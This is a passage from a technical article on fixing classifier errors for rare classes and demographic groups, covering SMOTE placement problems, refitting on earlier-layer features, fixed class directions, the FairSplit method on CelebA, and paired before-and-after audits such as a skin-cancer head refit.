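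SMOTE can also put examples in the wrong place. Suppose a rare class has three examples near −3 and three near +3, with the common class around 0. With the usual five neighbours, three of each rare example's neighbours are on the other side, so 60% of the artificial examples lie on lines that run through the common class.

Terven and colleagues tried to place artificial examples where they would be most informative. They moved each training example's embedding toward the class that the head was most likely to confuse it with, stopped at the boundary between the two classes, and trained the head to assign the new point to the original class. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on rare classes fell from 25.1% to 20.7%. For a rare example, the most confusing class is often a common one, so many artificial points lay near common classes and pulled the rare classes' weight vectors toward them. Choosing the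 other class at random gave 26.1%, but in only one run.

A generative model can add variety that interpolation can't, because it can produce entirely new images or texts. But if it was trained on the same skewed data, it may have learned little about the rare group and may produce common-group examples with superficial changes. Testing whether the generated examples help requires real examples from the group, so a developer should keep some of those out of training.

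### Changing the embedding

When a refit fails, it is worth checking earlier layers for the missing information before retraining the whole network, because the last layers sometimes discard features that a rare group needs. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted a new head to features selected from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

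An earlier version of the network may also be better for rare classes. *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked how far apart classes were in an embedding, relative to the scatter within each class, during training on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100. For rare classes, this measure peaked at the 120th pass through the data and then declined, while common classes continued to improve. A developer who has saved intermediate versions can refit a head on each.

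Sometimes the classes are separate overall but mixed in places. *Local Reference Geometry Residual Augmentation for Imbalanced Time Series Classification* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this mixing using the five nearest training neighbours of each rare example. It divides the share of neighbours that belong to other classes by the share expected by chance. If a class makes up 5% of the data and three of the five neighbours belong to other classes on average, the result is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. A value near 1 means that rare examples are no closer to one another than expected by chance.

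This ratio rose as Qiu and colleagues removed examples of the rare class. They then gave the head extra features describing each example's distance and direction from nearby cluster centres, which let a linear head use a slightly different boundary in each region. The added features improved results on time series such as sensor readings, even when combined with other boundary corrections.

**Fixed class directions.** To stop rare classes from merging, a developer can fix the weight vectors before training and let the network learn only the embedding. For $K$ classes, evenly spaced vectors of length 1 are

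$$w_k = \sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}\left(e_k - \frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\right)$$

where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ consists entirely of ones. With three classes, the first vector is (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), and each pair is 120 degrees apart. The developer can rotate the whole arrangement into any embedding with at least $K - 1$ dimensions.

Fixing the classifier's weight vectors rules out minority collapse in the head, but the embeddings may not line up with those vectors. Wang and colleagues calculated how this misalignment raises the error rate, and found that cosine similarity between class means and weight vectors was still low under existing methods of this kind. Fixed vectors also provide no information about what new members of a rare class look like.

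**Separating group information.** FairSplit, a method that Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, introduce, divides the embedding's coordinates into two sets and lets the head use only one of them. For coordinate $j$, let $V_j^{\text{class}}$ be its variation within classes and $V_j^{\text{group}}$ its variation within demographic groups. The method computes

$$b_j = \frac{V_j^{\text{group}}}{V_j^{\text{class}} + V_j^{\text{group}}}$$

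and keeps the coordinate if a running average of $b_j$ is above one half. A coordinate that varies little within each class but a lot within each group is useful for the label, so the head keeps it. Training also penalises statistical dependence between the kept coordinates and the group, and encourages it in the excluded ones.

The researchers tested it on CelebA, using the dataset's "attractive" label and the recorded gender. They measured the equalised-odds gap, which adds the difference in true positive rates between the groups to the difference in false positive rates and so can reach 200 points. In one test they cut one gender to 5% of the training data:

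| Training data | Method | Equalised-odds gap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | Ordinary training | 75.0 | 84.5% |
| Original shares | FairSplit | 5.2 | 80.4% |
| 95-to-5 split | Ordinary training | 79.3 | 84.1% |
| 95-to-5 split | FairSplit | 7.1 | 80.7% |

FairSplit almost removed the gap in both cases but lowered average precision by about four points. Rarity accounted for little of that gap, which was already 75.0 points before the researchers changed the shares. The more likely cause is the strong association between gender and the label, since the proportion of people labelled attractive differed by 40 points between the genders. An older method, which penalises dependence between the predictions and the group, reduced the gap to 7.2 points in the 95-to-5 test, so splitting the embedding may not have been necessary.

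Some error is unavoidable when a method makes prediction rates more equal than label rates. The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in label rates minus the difference in prediction rates. With the original shares, FairSplit reduced the difference in prediction rates to 18.3 points, so the two error rates must add up to at least 21.7 points. This much error may be acceptable for a subjective label such as attractiveness, but if a disease is more common in one group, similar prediction rates could mean more missed cases in that group. In a separate test on CelebA, FairSplit's loss in average precision rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points as the difference in label rates rose from 5 to 45 points.

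The method also needs reliable group labels for training. Randomly changing 30% of the labels removed the benefit, while omitting 30% preserved much of it. A small neural network could still recover gender from the kept coordinates with 94.5% accuracy, so a more flexible classifier might use that information.

### Accepting or rejecting a correction

The final test requires data not used for training, refitting or choosing a threshold. The auditor should run the old and new classifiers on the same people and count the cases where exactly one of them is right. Suppose that among 200 members of a rare group, the old classifier makes 30 errors and the new one makes 18. If these counts came from two separate samples of 200, the difference could be due to chance. But if the new classifier corrected 16 of the old errors and introduced 4, the net gain of 12 among the 20 changed cases is 2.7 standard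 errors above zero, which is strong evidence of an improvement.

Looking only at the worst group can hide harm to others. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, refitted the head of a skin cancer classifier. Nearly half of the benign training images, but none of the malignant ones, showed coloured patches on the skin. These are the accuracies for each group:

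| Images | Original head | Refitted head |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Among the test images without patches, the new head detected about 103 more cancers and raised about 275 more false alarms. The distance between the class centres in standard deviations, $\Delta$, measures how well a head separates the classes. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, the error rates give a $\Delta$ of 1.95 before the refit and 1.84 after it. The refit therefore moved the boundary for these images without improving the separation, and a different threshold might have achieved the same result.

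Le and colleagues also tested Waterbirds, where the same calculation gives a different result. With the original head, birds on land scored about 1.0 standard deviation too low and birds on water about 0.4 too high. After the refit, both displacements were below 0.2, and $\Delta$ hardly changed on either background. No single threshold could have corrected displacements in opposite directions, so here the head needed new weights.

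Calibration needs to be checked separately in every group, because most of these corrections change the scores. Terven and colleagues recommend studying calibration separately for rare and common classes, since their accuracy results do not cover it.

The auditor should compare every group's error rates before and after the correction, not just the gap between them. If errors fall from 20% to 12% in the rare group and rise from 5% to 6% in the common one, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 6, mostly because the rare group is better served. If errors stay at 20% in the rare group and rise from 5% to 14% in the common one, the gap also shrinks to 6 points, but nobody benefits. In the face experiment, the most even mix lowered accuracy for every group. When a correction helps one group and harms another, someone has to decide whether the trade is acceptable, based on how many people are affected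 and how much harm each kind of error does.
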